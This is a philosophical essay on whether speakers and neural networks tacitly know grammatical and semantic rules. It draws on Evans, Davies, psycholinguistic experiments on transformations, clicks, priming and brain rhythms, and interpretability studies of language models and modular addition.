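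Evans believed that a good account of the brain would settle the matter, but Wright thinks scientists would first need facts about learning and loss to decide which brain states to count as separate. He also points out that the philosophers writing theories of meaning for English had hardly looked at such facts. They relied on shared intuitions about meaning and mostly used categories invented by the logician Gottlob Frege. This was a strange way to test their theories if Evans was right about what those theories claimed.

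Wright also complains that Evans's account is circular. Evans explains knowing *a* by what the speaker would judge if she also knew a predicate, and he explains knowing a predicate by what she would judge if she also knew a name. Anyone who understands neither kind of knowledge will learn little from either explanation. Wright concedes that understanding words is interdependent in this way. The complaint also matters less if we can identify a state by its place among the causes of the speaker's judgements, as Davies went on to do.

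### When forgetting misleads

The philosopher Martin Davies developed Evans's idea in the 1980s and found a case in which a test based on forgetting gives the wrong result. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (Thornton, 2020) describes the case. A phrasebook speaker keeps her hundred meanings in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, which depend on two kinds of nutrient. We can picture one kind flowing along the rows and the other along the columns. When the supply to one row fails, she loses the meanings of all ten sentences containing *a* at once, exactly as if she had forgotten the name. But she never had an entry for the name. She lost the ten meanings together because their cells shared a nutrient supply, which has nothing to do with what the sentences mean.

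Davies therefore added a test of how speakers revise what they take sentences to mean. Suppose both speakers discover that *Fa* means that Tom is bald, because *a* is Tom's name, not John's. The dictionary speaker changes one entry and then takes *Ga* to be about Tom too, while the phrasebook speaker corrects one cell and still thinks *Ga* is about John.

Thornton asks why revision couldn't have an explanation like the nutrient one. Perhaps some odd wiring rewrites the rest of the row whenever one cell changes. But such wiring is much less likely to arise by accident than a shared food supply. It would have to replace John with Tom in every cell while leaving baldness, happiness and the rest unchanged. That requires separating what the name contributes to each meaning from what the predicate contributes, and it is hard to see what a phrasebook speaker who could do this would still lack.

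Davies turned these ideas into a general requirement. In the 21-axiom theory, ten derivations use the axiom for *a*. Davies requires the speaker's ten corresponding acts of understanding to share a mechanism, so that the causes inside her mirror the derivations in the theory. He calls the shared mechanism a *causal common factor* and calls a process with the right common factors *causally systematic*.

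Wright noticed that Evans required only twenty states in the dictionary speaker for a theory with 21 axioms. Anyone with the twenty dispositions Evans described would already understand every sentence, so they would not need another state for the axiom that combines words. Evans's states better match a third theory, which Thornton also discusses. It has twenty axioms and builds the combining rule into the axiom for each predicate: "*F* joined to a name makes a sentence that is true if and only if what the name refers to is bald."

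A change in what sentences mean could distinguish all three theories. Suppose the community starts using *Fa* to mean that John is not bald, and reverses the meanings of all the other sentences in the same way. The table gives the number of separate changes a speaker would have to make under each theory.

| Theory true of the speaker | *a* turns out to be Tom's name | Every sentence reverses its meaning |
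|---|---|---|
| 100 axioms | 10 | 100 |
| 20 axioms | 1 | 10 |
| 21 axioms | 1 | 1 |

We would have some reason to think that a speaker had a separate mechanism for combining words if she adjusted to the reversal all at once, but not if she had to relearn the predicates one by one.

### Level 1.5

Davies's requirement constrains more than the answers a system gives, but it doesn't specify the steps that produce them. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke proposed a level of explanation for claims of this kind.

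*Marr's computational level and delineating phenomena* describes the three levels of analysis proposed by David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. The computational level defines the task that a system performs. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, for instance in decimal or binary, and the procedure that turns inputs into outputs. The implementational level covers the system's physical parts.

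Peacocke (1986), in *Explanation in Computational Psychology*, inserted "level 1.5" between the computational and algorithmic levels. A description at level 1.5 identifies the information that an algorithm draws on, without giving the algorithm. Two dictionary speakers who look up the name and the predicate in opposite orders use different algorithms but draw on the same 21 pieces of information. The phrasebook speaker performs the same task but draws on a hundred pieces.

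Linguists can sensibly say, at Level 1.5, that a grammar identifies the information speakers use, without claiming to know what happens in speakers from moment to moment. They still need evidence about speakers to support this claim, just as Devitt said they do to choose between equivalent grammars.

### A list with causal notes

Wright doubts that any of this evidence supports a theory about the meanings of words. Someone could add notes about causes to the hundred-axiom list, such as "one state of the brain helps the speaker understand every sentence containing *a*." The list and notes together would predict the same patterns of learning and loss as the 21-axiom theory, without mentioning what *a* refers to. According to Thornton, Wright also suggested that the inner organisation might reflect only the speaker's sensitivity to the form of sentences, not their meaning. The philosopher Alexander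 Miller replied that a theory meant to give the right meanings for sentences is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms mention.

How meanings are revised seems to provide a better answer than Miller's reply, which makes the dispute sound like one about labels. When *a* turns out to be Tom's name, Tom replaces John in the meanings of ten sentences. Saying only that one state contributes to ten sentences doesn't predict this, because it leaves out what the state contributes. If we add that the state contributes John, we have more or less written the axiom for *a*.

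Wright prefers to start from a different kind of question, such as how pigeons find their way home. A theorist could write a program that turns what a pigeon can sense into instructions about where to fly, and scientists could then find out how pigeons embody such a program. The parts of the brain need not match the program's axioms one to one, and scientists need not assume that pigeons believe the axioms. Wright admits that the meaning of "embody" is not yet clear. Without some requirement like Davies's, a phrasebook speaker might embody the 21-axiom theory too, just by giving the right answers.

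### Is tacit knowledge a kind of knowledge?

Evans did not think that the dictionary speaker believes her axioms. He compared the state for a word with the state of a rat that avoids a poison after getting sick from it. A person who believes that something is poisonous can use the belief in many ways. She might hide the substance from her children, slip it to an enemy, or take small daily doses to build up resistance. The rat only avoids the poison. Evans thought that tacit knowledge of an axiom is similarly limited, because a speaker can use it only to speak and understand her language. It doesn't combine with her beliefs to produce new ones, and she need not have the concepts that a theorist uses to describe it.

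Thornton concludes that such a state "isn't any form of knowledge", because even if Evans and Davies have found the right causes, the speaker has no grasp of the axioms and can't give or weigh reasons for them. That seems fair as a point about the word "knowledge", but it doesn't affect the causal claim that the dictionary speaker has one mechanism for *a* and the phrasebook speaker has none. It also leaves open whether this mechanism represents anything or is only a cause that happens to be in the right place.

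### Information, use and error

The philosopher William Ramsey complained in 2017 that neural network researchers call almost any cause between input and output a representation. If that usage is correct, saying that a system contains representations tells us very little about it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, tries to fix this with four conditions that are together sufficient for an inner state to represent something. The state must carry information about the thing, and the system must be able to exploit that information. Exploiting it must enable the system to behave reliably in ways that relate to the thing, and the state must be part of the mechanism behind that behaviour. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed a shorter list in 2023: information, use and the possibility of error.

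Information is the easiest requirement to meet. Yetman measures it as *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains when you know Y. If the ten names are equally common, the uncertainty about which one a sentence contains is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. An inner state with a different value for each name removes all of this uncertainty. A state that only separates *a* to *e* from *f* to *j* leaves five candidates and about 2.32 bits of uncertainty, so it carries 1 bit of information about the name.

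The phrasebook speaker fully meets this requirement. She has a different state for each sentence, so anyone who could examine that state would know which name she had heard. But her mind never uses the name separately from the rest of the sentence. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, raise the same worry about a network trained on a board game. An investigator might find a record of the moves in the network's activations and use it to work out the position, even though the network had never worked out the position.

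So the system must use the information as information. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto. Someone who navigates by the map uses what it shows about the streets, but someone who mops up milk with it does not. The map also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent that ink, because nobody's behaviour towards the ink depends on the map. To test whether the dictionary speaker uses her state for *a* as information about the name, we could change it into her state for *b*. If she does, she should now take *Fa* to mean that Harry is bald. If she merely became confused, the state might be a cause of her understanding without standing for anything.

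Some theories require a representation to share the structure of what it represents, and others require it to result from something like natural selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet these requirements as well as those on information and causal effect.

Harding's last criterion is that the state must be able to misrepresent. The philosopher Nicholas Shea had similarly held that correct representation explains success and incorrect representation explains failure. Yetman rejects the criterion because success and failure also depend on how a system uses the state. A driver who keeps to the highways will do well with a map that is right only about the highways, while a walker who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will get lost.

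These examples refute a simple link between error and failure, but they are little reason to drop Harding's criterion, which only requires that error be possible. The driver's map is wrong about most of Toronto, though he never suffers for it. We can call it wrong because it is a map. If it couldn't be wrong, it would be hard to explain how it differed from any other piece of paper that affected where he went.

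The possibility of error also helps distinguish representing a word from representing a rule. If somebody mumbles *b* and the dictionary speaker hears *a*, her state is wrong about which word he said but not about what *a* refers to. She is wrong about the reference if she has learned that *a* refers to Harry while everyone around her uses it for John. She will then misunderstand all ten sentences containing *a* in the same way, and other speakers can correct her.

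This is a problem for Chomsky, at least as Slezak interprets him. If a speaker's knowledge of her language consists in her rules and isn't about anything else, the rules can't be wrong about anything. Her neighbours may have different rules, but hers are still the correct rules of her own language. By the error criterion, her rules therefore don't represent her language, although they could still cause her speech and meet Davies's requirement.

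### Rules written out

The most demanding criterion is explicit representation. The earlier machine that worked from a stored grammar would meet it, and so would a machine that stored the 21 axioms as text and looked them up. The dictionary speaker might not, because her mechanism for *a* could make her think of John whenever she hears the name without containing any statement that the name refers to him.

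Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, suggests that an observer can read explicit rules off a system, whereas finding tacit ones takes a lot of interpretation. This describes how investigators work, but it makes the difference depend partly on their tools, and a better microscope shouldn't turn a tacit rule into an explicit one. Budding also offers a definition that avoids this problem, which says that rules are tacit if nobody could, even in principle, describe what the inner structures guiding the system mean. But this definition counts too few rules as tacit, since it would make the dictionary speaker's knowledge explicit as soon as we could say that one of her states stands for John. It seems simpler to ask whether the system applies the rule by consulting a statement of it.

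Explicit rules don't have to be beliefs in Evans's sense either. The machine could print its axioms or use them to check someone else's translation only if its designer gave it other programs that could read them. If only the program that interprets sentences can read them, the axioms are as isolated from the rest of the system as the rat's aversion is from the rest of its mind.

### Language models and shared causes

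In 1990 Davies concluded that neural networks generally could not have tacit knowledge. In addition to causal systematicity, he required that inputs and outputs have meanings and that inputs with the same meaning share some physical property, so that each can engage the same mechanism. Evans's language meets the last requirement because every sentence about John contains the letter *a*. But a network's activations for *coffee* in "drinking coffee" may differ from those in "a cup of coffee", and the two may have no pattern in common.

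Andy Clark (1990), in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, describes a view of connectionist networks that was common at the time. On this view, a theory made of rules describes an idealised part of what a network does, but no knowledge of those rules, even tacit, produces that behaviour. Clark contrasts this with a "rogue" view, on which one system, or one aspect of a system, does embody the rules.

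Budding argues that modern language models can have tacit knowledge. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She thinks this similarity can serve as Davies's shared property, because it leads the model to process inputs with similar meanings in similar ways. Her main evidence comes from experiments published in 2022 by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited a model's weights to change its answer about one fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The model's answers to rephrased versions of the question usually changed too, while most of its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same.

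This is a version of Davies's revision test, and the outcome is roughly what he would require. But similar embeddings alone wouldn't show that inputs share a mechanism, because a device that copied the answer to the most similar stored question would also treat similar inputs alike. Budding's case therefore depends mostly on the edits. She acknowledges that the edits sometimes failed to spread or spread too far, and that in a later study, edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well. The experiments also used GPT-J, a model already old by 2025.

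The edits also concerned a smaller unit than Evans's name. When the dictionary speaker learns that *a* is Tom's name, she changes her mind about ten different facts. Editing the location of the Eiffel Tower changes many sentences, but they all express or depend on one fact. This suggests that the model has a common cause for that fact, but not that it has one for the tower's name or for a rule of grammar.

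### Are language models look-up tables?

Yetman addresses a more basic doubt about whether language models contain any representations at all. Some critics describe these models as enormous look-up tables that return patterns memorised from their training text. A plain look-up table can't handle new inputs. For example, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12.

One of Yetman's examples is a 2023 study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They left a quarter of the possible lines of play out of the training data. When they tested the model on games that included those lines, 99.98 percent of its moves were legal.

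Another is a study of colours by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022). They gave a language model sixty examples pairing colour names with codes, which were three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. All the examples came from one part of the spectrum, and the model then had to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34 percent of the time. When the researchers matched codes and names at random, this fell to 13 percent. They also rotated the whole set of colours, so that each code got a different name but the colours kept their positions relative to one another. The model scored 36 percent on these pairs, which it can hardly have memorised from its training text.

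Yetman says that such tests don't prove that a model uses representations, but he thinks they make a plain look-up table very unlikely in these cases. That seems right. The colour scores are low, but they may understate the model's ability, since "wine" counted as a mistake when the expected answer was "dark red".

A critic can reply that language models are fuzzier lookup tables, which find the closest stored entry instead of an exact match. Yetman imagines a translation program that groups English words by their pairs of neighbouring letters. The program has no entry for *kitty*, but translates it as *chaton*, French for "kitten", because *kitty* and *kitten* share *ki*, *it* and *tt*. He answers that this program has representations too, because it compares each new word with stored information about letter pairs.

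He is probably right by his own criteria, but his conclusion is then compatible with much of what the critics believe. A model could meet all four of his conditions by representing features of its input and copying whatever worked for similar inputs in the past. The program that forms a past tense by copying the most similar known verb would also meet them. It represents how verbs sound but has no rule for adding *-ed*.

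## Do experiments show that people use the grammarian's rules?

Evans made his predictions about learning and loss for an invented language of a hundred sentences. In the early 1960s, psychologists began looking for grammatical rules in English speakers, mostly by measuring how hard people found different sentences.

The rules came from Chomsky's 1957 grammar, which had two kinds. Rules like S → NP VP build a tree, and *transformations* turn one tree into another. The passive transformation, for example, takes the structure behind *The guard checked my pass* and produces *My pass was checked by the guard*. Other transformations made negatives and questions. Linguists later called the tree before any transformations the *deep structure* and the final tree the *surface structure*.

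If listeners go through the grammar's steps, or undo them one by one, a sentence with more steps should be harder to understand. Fodor, Bever and Garrett (1968), in *The Development of Psychological Models for Speech Recognition*, call this the *derivational theory of complexity*. The strongest form of the theory predicts that two sentences are equally hard if they need the same number of rules, and that otherwise the one that needs more is always harder.

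### Counting transformations

In 1964 the psychologists George Miller and Kathryn McKean showed people a sentence and told them how to change it, for instance from active to passive. People pressed a button once they had the new sentence in mind. The table shows how much longer each change took, on average, than leaving the sentence unchanged.

| Change | Extra seconds |
|---|---|
| Active to negative | 1.13 |
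| Active to passive | 1.43 |
| Passive to negative passive | 1.66 |
| Negative to negative passive | 1.87 |
| Active to negative passive | 2.74 |
| Negative to passive | 3.50 |

The first two times add up to 2.56 seconds, which is close to the 2.74 seconds people needed to make both changes at once, so each transformation seemed to take its own fixed time.

But the last row doesn't fit. In the grammar, transformations apply only to underlying structures, so someone who starts with a negative sentence has to undo the negation first. She then needs one transformation to reach the passive, but two to reach the negative passive, because she has to restore the negation. The negative passive should therefore take longer, but people produced it in about half the time the passive took. Fodor and colleagues concluded that people were using strategies that did not come directly from the grammar.

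The best early evidence for the theory came from a 1965 experiment by Harris Savin and Ellen Perchonock, which avoided this problem because nobody had to change one sentence into another. People heard a sentence followed by eight unrelated words, then repeated the sentence and as many of the words as they could. The more memory a sentence takes up, the fewer words people should recall. After a plain active sentence, they recalled 5.27 words on average. They recalled 0.72 fewer after a passive sentence, 0.83 fewer after a negative one, and 1.79 fewer after a sentence that was both, not far from the 1.55 that simple addition would give. Sentence length did not explain the result.

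### Extra rules that made no difference

Other transformations seemed to cost nothing. People found *John phoned the girl up* no harder than *John phoned up the girl*, though the grammar derived the first from the second. Fodor, Jenkins and Saporta compared three sentences in 1965:

- John swims faster than Bob swims.
- John swims faster than Bob.
- John swims faster than Bob does.

The first sentence needs the fewest steps, because the others delete the second *swims* and the last then adds *does*. It should have been the easiest to recognise, but it took people the longest, and there was no detectable difference between the times for the other two. Adding rules for the verb also had little effect. When Jacques Mehler asked people to recall sentences like *The boy could have been hitting the ball*, they mistakenly simplified the verb 155 times and made it more complicated 157 times.

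The most influential failed prediction was about passives. In 1966 Dan Slobin had people judge whether sentences matched pictures. They took longer with passives than with actives when either person could have done the action, as in *The boy was hit by the girl*, but not when only one participant could have, as in *The flowers are being watered by the girl*. Both sentences have the same grammatical form, so a passive transformation should have slowed people down in both. But this result is disputed too. *The role of grammars in models of language use* (Berwick and Weinberg, 1983) reports that Kenneth Forster and Ilmar Olbrei found in 1973 that passives took longer in a different task, and that the difference between the two kinds of passive disappeared once the sentences were equally plausible.

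Fodor, Bever and Garrett thought that listeners rely on clues to a sentence's structure instead of reversing its derivation. One clue is the main verb. *Resented* can take a noun phrase or a clause, as in *resented that he had to go*, while *disobeyed* takes only a noun phrase. In one experiment, 32 people had a minute to put scrambled words in order. Seventeen of the thirty sentences caused more errors with a verb like *resented*, and five caused more with a verb like *disobeyed*, though the finished sentences had the same structure. This suggests that people use grammatical information about verbs, but not that they apply the grammar's rules. In their textbook *The Psychology of Language* (1974), the three concluded that the grammar "is probably not concretely realized" in the system people use to understand speech.

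### What did the failures refute?

The prediction that passives take longer than actives assumes that the grammar is right to include a passive transformation, that listeners perform a mental step corresponding to it, and that each step adds to the total time. If passives take no longer, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the experiment doesn't show which.

Researchers gave up different assumptions. In 1978 the linguist Joan Bresnan changed the grammar. She proposed that speakers store a passive verb like *was checked* with a template showing that its subject is the thing checked, so understanding a passive takes one look-up, just as an active does. Fodor and colleagues kept the grammar but dropped the assumption that mental steps match the grammar's steps. Berwick and Weinberg kept both but dropped the assumption that the steps happen one after another. When a listener recognises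 *was checked*, she can start the passive step while she is still fitting the verb into the tree. If each job takes a tenth of a second, doing both at once takes a tenth of a second instead of two tenths.

Berwick and Weinberg conclude that we can't use this kind of evidence to choose between the rival grammars until we have an independent theory of how much people can compute at once. They are right, but their point also weakens the early successes. If we can explain away every missing delay by supposing that steps overlap, the delays that do appear aren't strong evidence for the steps.

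The grammar was also changing quickly. Fortis (2023), in *Generative complexity and psycholinguistics*, describes an objection that Miller and McKean had miscounted, because making *Jane liked the old woman* negative also requires adding *did*. Chomsky's 1965 revision of the theory made their result defensible again, but as a measure of deep structures rather than transformations. The psychologist Judith Greene warned in 1972 that linguists could count the results they liked as evidence about language and attribute the rest to memory or attention.

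In his doctoral thesis, Colin Phillips later reviewed the experiments and concluded that linguists had abandoned the theory too easily, because the awkward results never seriously challenged it. He may be right about a loose version, on which more complicated derivations tend to be harder. But the sentences about John and Bob contradict the strong version, on which difficulty depends only on the number of rules, unless we change the grammar or the timing assumption.

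### Moving clicks

Fodor and colleagues rejected the derivational theory, but they thought there was abundant evidence that people recover the structures a grammar assigns. They doubted only that people use the grammar's operations to do it. Some of their evidence came from experiments in which listeners heard a recorded sentence containing a brief click and often misjudged where the click was. Fodor and Bever suggested in *The psychological reality of linguistic segments* (1965) that listeners take in a phrase as a unit that resists interruption, so a click inside the phrase seems to come at its edge.

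They played 30 sentences to 36 people, with the sentence in one ear and the click in the other. The listeners wrote down each sentence and marked where they had heard the click. They were wrong 80 percent of the time, and 66 percent of the errors were toward the sentence's main boundary. If the boundary had made no difference, we would expect about half of the errors to be toward it.

Speakers often pause or change pitch at a boundary, so listeners might have been responding to the sound. In 1966 Garrett, Bever and Fodor ruled this out by splicing tape. They used pairs like these, in which everything from *George* onwards was the same piece of recording:

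- In order to catch his train George drove furiously to the station.
- The reporters assigned to George drove furiously to the station.

The main boundary comes before *George* in the first sentence and after it in the second. In the first, nine people put the click just before *George* and nobody put it just after. In the second, one put it before and eleven put it after. Four of the six pairs showed a clear difference, and the other two showed a weaker one in the same direction.

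The best rival explanation is that people heard the click correctly, or didn't hear it clearly, then guessed a natural-looking place for it. In 1973 Arthur Reber encouraged people to respond even when a sentence contained no click, and they tended to put the imaginary clicks at grammatical boundaries. Bever, Hurtig and Handel compared sentences that contained a tone with sentences that didn't, and argued that guessing couldn't explain the whole effect (*Response Biases Do Not Account for the Effect of Clause Structure*, 1975).

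A simpler way around the problem is to ask people to press a key as soon as they hear the click, so that they don't have to remember where it was. Holmes and Forster did this in *Detection of extraneous signals during sentence recognition* (1970), in two experiments with 40 people each. People responded up to 0.036 seconds faster when the click fell between two clauses than when it fell inside one. This suggests that people have less work to do at the end of a clause, and it can't be a bias in guessing.

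But the effect was not reliable at smaller boundaries, such as the one between *many academics* and *assembled for the conference*. This boundary, between subject and predicate, is the main division of the sentence in the verb-object grammar of *The guard checked my pass*. So the click experiments are good evidence that listeners divide speech into clauses, as both small grammars do, but little evidence about the grouping on which the grammars differ.

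Chomsky was unimpressed for a different reason. He thought linguists already had much better evidence for the phrase boundaries, so when listeners heard the clicks as shifted to those boundaries, psychologists learned that the method worked. In the same way, when a new thermometer reads 100 degrees in boiling water, we learn that the thermometer works. In a 1992 essay, which *Chomsky 1992 (part 2)* reproduces with a lecturer's comments, he calls the clicks "more of a discovery about the validity of the experiment than about phrase boundaries". He took a similar view of brain recordings that distinguish different kinds of ungrammatical sentence.

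This is fair for a boundary that nobody disputes. Chomsky also accepted that a reliable enough click test might settle cases where the linguistic evidence is indecisive. Quine's puzzle about equivalent grammars is such a case, because the linguistic evidence fits either grouping. The click test can't help with that puzzle if it works only where linguists already agree.

### Repeating a structure

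People tend to reuse sentence structures they have just encountered, which psychologists call *structural priming*. Kathryn Bock demonstrated this in *Syntactic Persistence in Language Production* (1986). Her participants thought they were taking a memory test, in which they repeated sentences and described unrelated pictures. Someone who has just repeated *The guard gave the pass to the driver* is more likely to describe the next picture as *A girl is showing a book to her friend* than as *A girl is showing her friend a book*.

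Syntactic priming, the tendency to reuse the structure of a recent sentence, is one of the more dependable findings about language. In *A meta-analysis of syntactic priming in language production*, Mahowald, James and colleagues (2016) combined the results of 73 articles. They estimated that if people would otherwise choose a structure half the time, they choose it 63 percent of the time after a sentence with the same structure, and 77 percent of the time if the two sentences also share a word such as the verb.

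Priming avoids one of Quine's complaints, because nobody asks the speaker what the constituents of a sentence are, so she doesn't have to understand the question. In *An experimental approach to linguistic representation* (2017), Holly Branigan and Martin Pickering argue that if one sentence primes another, and the two don't share words, meaning or rhythm, then the speaker must represent something about their structure in the same way. They therefore think linguists should stop relying on judgements of which sentences sound acceptable. In their view, the priming results support a single, fairly shallow level of syntax, with no deep structure behind it.

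Their case draws on an experiment that bears directly on the passive transformation. In *Framing sentences* (1990), Bock and Helga Loebell used sentences like these:

- The 747 was alerted by the airport's control tower.
- The 747 was landing by the airport's control tower.

Only the first sentence is passive. In the second, the control tower doesn't do anything, and no transformational grammar would derive the sentence with the passive rule. But both sentences have the same surface arrangement of phrases, and both made people more likely to describe a new picture with a passive. If priming reactivated the passive rule, only the first should have had this effect.

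Both sentences contain *was* and *by*, which could explain the priming. Ziegler, Bencini and colleagues (2019) tested this in *How abstract is syntax?* They found that *The 747 has landed near the airport control tower* didn't prime passives, though its phrases are arranged in much the same way. So the earlier experiment, long a favourite example of priming by phrase structure alone, may depend on those words. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that overlaps in meaning, word form and rhythm could explain many of the other examples too.

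Phoebe Gaston, Nick Huang and Colin Phillips object more generally, in *The logic of syntactic priming and acceptability judgments* (2017), that Branigan and Pickering have no theory of why priming happens. Without one, we can't tell which shared features should produce priming, and a failure to find it needn't mean that speakers represent two sentences differently. The derivational theory failed because of another form of the same difficulty. The difficulty is less serious here because finding priming still shows that two sentences have something in common for the speaker, though the experimenter has to find out what.

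What they have in common also needn't be a rule. In 2006 Franklin Chang, Gary Dell and Bock built a neural network that learned to produce sentences by predicting each next word. They didn't program in any grammatical rules, and they let it keep learning during the test. Processing a sentence then changed the network's weights slightly and made it more likely to use the same structure again, much as people do.

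### Rhythms in the brain

In *Cortical tracking of hierarchical linguistic structures in connected speech* (2016), Nai Ding and colleagues looked for phrases in brain activity. They played four-syllable Chinese sentences at a steady four syllables a second, with no pauses or pitch changes to mark the phrases. A similar English sentence would be *new plans gave hope*. At this rate, words arrive four times a second, two-word phrases end twice a second, and sentences end once a second.

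The researchers recorded the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. In Chinese speakers, the activity rose and fell at all three rates. In people who didn't know Chinese, it followed only the syllables. Since nothing in the sound repeated at the two slower rates, the Chinese speakers must have supplied those rhythms themselves.

Stefan Frank and Jinbiao Yang offered another explanation in *Lexical representation explains cortical entrainment during speech comprehension* (2018). They replaced each word with its embedding, a list of numbers calculated from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Their model processed one word at a time and never combined words into phrases, yet these numbers rose and fell at the phrase and sentence rates too.

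If we write 1 for a noun and 0 for any other word, *New plans gave hope* becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, which repeats every half second. If we write 1 for an adjective instead, it becomes 1, 0, 0, 0, which repeats every second. So a brain that responded slightly differently to nouns, verbs and adjectives would show both rhythms, even if it never grouped the words.

To separate the explanations, researchers need word lists with the same regular pattern but no phrases. *Grammatical category and the neural processing of phrases* (Burroughs, Kazanina and Houghton, 2021) compared a stream of alternating adjectives and nouns, such as *cold food loud room*, with one of alternating adjectives and verbs, such as *rough give ill tell*. Both streams repeat every two words, but a rhythm at that rate appeared in listeners' brains only when the pairs formed phrases. *Hierarchy, not lexical regularity, modulates low-frequency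 neural synchrony during language comprehension* (Lo, Tung and colleagues, 2022) reversed the words within each phrase, turning *white sheep eat grass* into *sheep white grass eat*. Each type of word still occurred once a second, so Frank and Yang's explanation predicts that the rhythms should remain, but they disappeared in the 31 Mandarin speakers tested.

These results count strongly against the word-by-word explanation. The rhythms could still come from understanding, since the scrambled lists make no sense. *Effects of structure and meaning on cortical tracking of linguistic units in naturalistic speech* (Coopmans, de Hoop and colleagues, 2022) gives some reason to doubt this. It found no consistent difference in how closely Dutch speakers' brains followed phrases in ordinary sentences and in grammatical sentences that made no sense.

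So listeners seem to group words, but it is less clear that the rhythm has much to do with grammar. In *Low-frequency neural activity reflects rule-based chunking during speech listening* (2020), Jin, Lu and Ding asked people to group a stream of words into pairs, sometimes with similar meanings and sometimes with dissimilar ones. Brain activity followed whichever pairs the task required. This is further evidence against Frank and Yang, but it also means that a rhythm can follow groups that no grammar of the language contains. People might also be silently giving the words a regular beat, as they do with a ticking clock.

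Nor does the rhythm identify the grammar. Suppose that the brain responds more strongly the more multi-word units a word completes. The two small grammars then give these numbers:

| | new | plans | gave | hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb-object grammar | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Subject-verb grammar | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the verb-object grammar, *plans* completes *new plans*, and *hope* completes both *gave hope* and the sentence, so the even-numbered words complete all three units. In the subject-verb grammar, *plans* still completes *new plans* and *hope* the sentence, but *gave* completes *new plans gave*, so the even-numbered words complete two of the three. Because even-numbered words complete more units than odd-numbered ones in both grammars, both predict a rhythm at the phrase rate. The verb-object grammar predicts a stronger one, but nobody could use that difference to choose between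 the grammars without knowing how strongly the brain responds to each completed unit.

### From phrases to rules

Hunter (2019) distinguishes theories that state conditions a finished tree must meet from theories that give a procedure for building it. The first kind makes the fairly clear claim that someone who understands a sentence has a mental structure corresponding to its tree. The key-press results and the brain rhythms support a claim like this, at least about clauses and simple phrases. A procedure could produce the correct tree even if nobody arrives at the tree that way.

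Listeners could hardly be following the procedure in most grammars. Phillips and Lewis (2013), in *Derivational Order in Syntax*, point out that most formal theories either build sentences from the bottom of the tree up, typically from right to left, or don't build them in any order. A bottom-up version of the verb-object grammar joins *my* to *pass*, then adds *checked*, and finally *the guard*. A listener hears *the guard* first and can't wait for the end of the sentence to start analyzing it. She might still use the information in the rule VP → V NP, which is all that a description at Peacocke's level 1.5 would claim, but she would have to use it in a different order.

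The evidence for particular rules is therefore much weaker than the evidence for phrases. Psychologists have tested the passive more than any other rule, and the evidence for it is poor. Passives sometimes take longer to process than actives and sometimes don't, and a sentence that isn't passive can prime one that is. A listener who grouped *my pass* by applying NP → Det N, and another who grouped it because it resembled thousands of phrases she had heard, could give the same results in every experiment described here. A researcher could try to tell them apart by changing that one rule in a person and checking whether every noun phrase changed with it, but nobody knows how to do this.

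## Does a neural network that gives the right answers use the rule?

Researchers can read and change every number in an artificial neural network, whereas nobody can change one rule in a speaker's head. They can also train a network on a task whose rule they already know, so they don't have to guess the rule as a linguist does. Once the network gives the right answers, they can examine how it computes them and compare that method with the rule.

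The argument over such networks began in 1986, when the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small network to turn the sounds of an English verb into the sounds of its past tense. Nobody programmed in a rule for adding *-ed*, but the network learned to add it to many verbs that were not in its training data. For a while it also added *-ed* to irregular verbs it had previously got right, as children do. Rumelhart and McClelland took this as a case where rules describe behaviour without producing it.

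Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the network wasn't even good at the task. It turned *mail* into *membled*, for instance. Because it received only the sounds of words, it also had to give *ring* and *wring* the same past tense, though people say *rang* and *wrung*. And it could learn rules found in no human language, a complaint that Chomsky and his colleagues later made about language models.

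These failures counted against one network, and a better one might avoid them. Pinker and Prince also drew a more lasting distinction, which Veres (2022) explains in *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*. In an *implementational* network, groups of units carry out the steps of a system of rules. Veres mentions networks that learned to handle strings like *aaabbb*, with equal numbers of *a*s and *b*s, by using some units as counters. In an *eliminative* network, the parts don't map onto the rules in any principled way, and the rules are only a convenient approximation. Only an eliminative network would be a real alternative to the theory that people have a grammar in their heads.

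Veres adds that language models now write computer programs, and that people designed programming languages to have grammars. A network's success with a language therefore can't show that the language has no grammar. That is right, but these grammars consist of what Devitt calls structure rules, which leave open how a person or a network produces a correct program.

### Two ways to add on a clock

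Arithmetic allows a cleaner comparison. *Modular addition* is addition on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2 because the count starts again after 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on a clock with 59 numbers, from 0 to 58, so that 50 + 20 = 11. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, so a network could in principle store all the answers, like the machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. Block's machine converses like an adult by looking up replies that a large team prepared in advance, as Millière and Buckner (2024) recount in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*.

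In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a network trained on modular addition and found that it added numbers by rotating around a circle. Zhong and colleagues call this method the *clock*. On an ordinary clock with 0 in place of 12, for example, each hour adds 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. These angles add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is the position of 2.

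The network holds the coordinates of each point (its cosine and sine) instead of the angle. The coordinates of 8 are (−0.5, −0.87) and those of 6 are (−1, 0). The network finds the coordinates of the sum by multiplying:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87

The result, (0.5, 0.87), is the position of 2.

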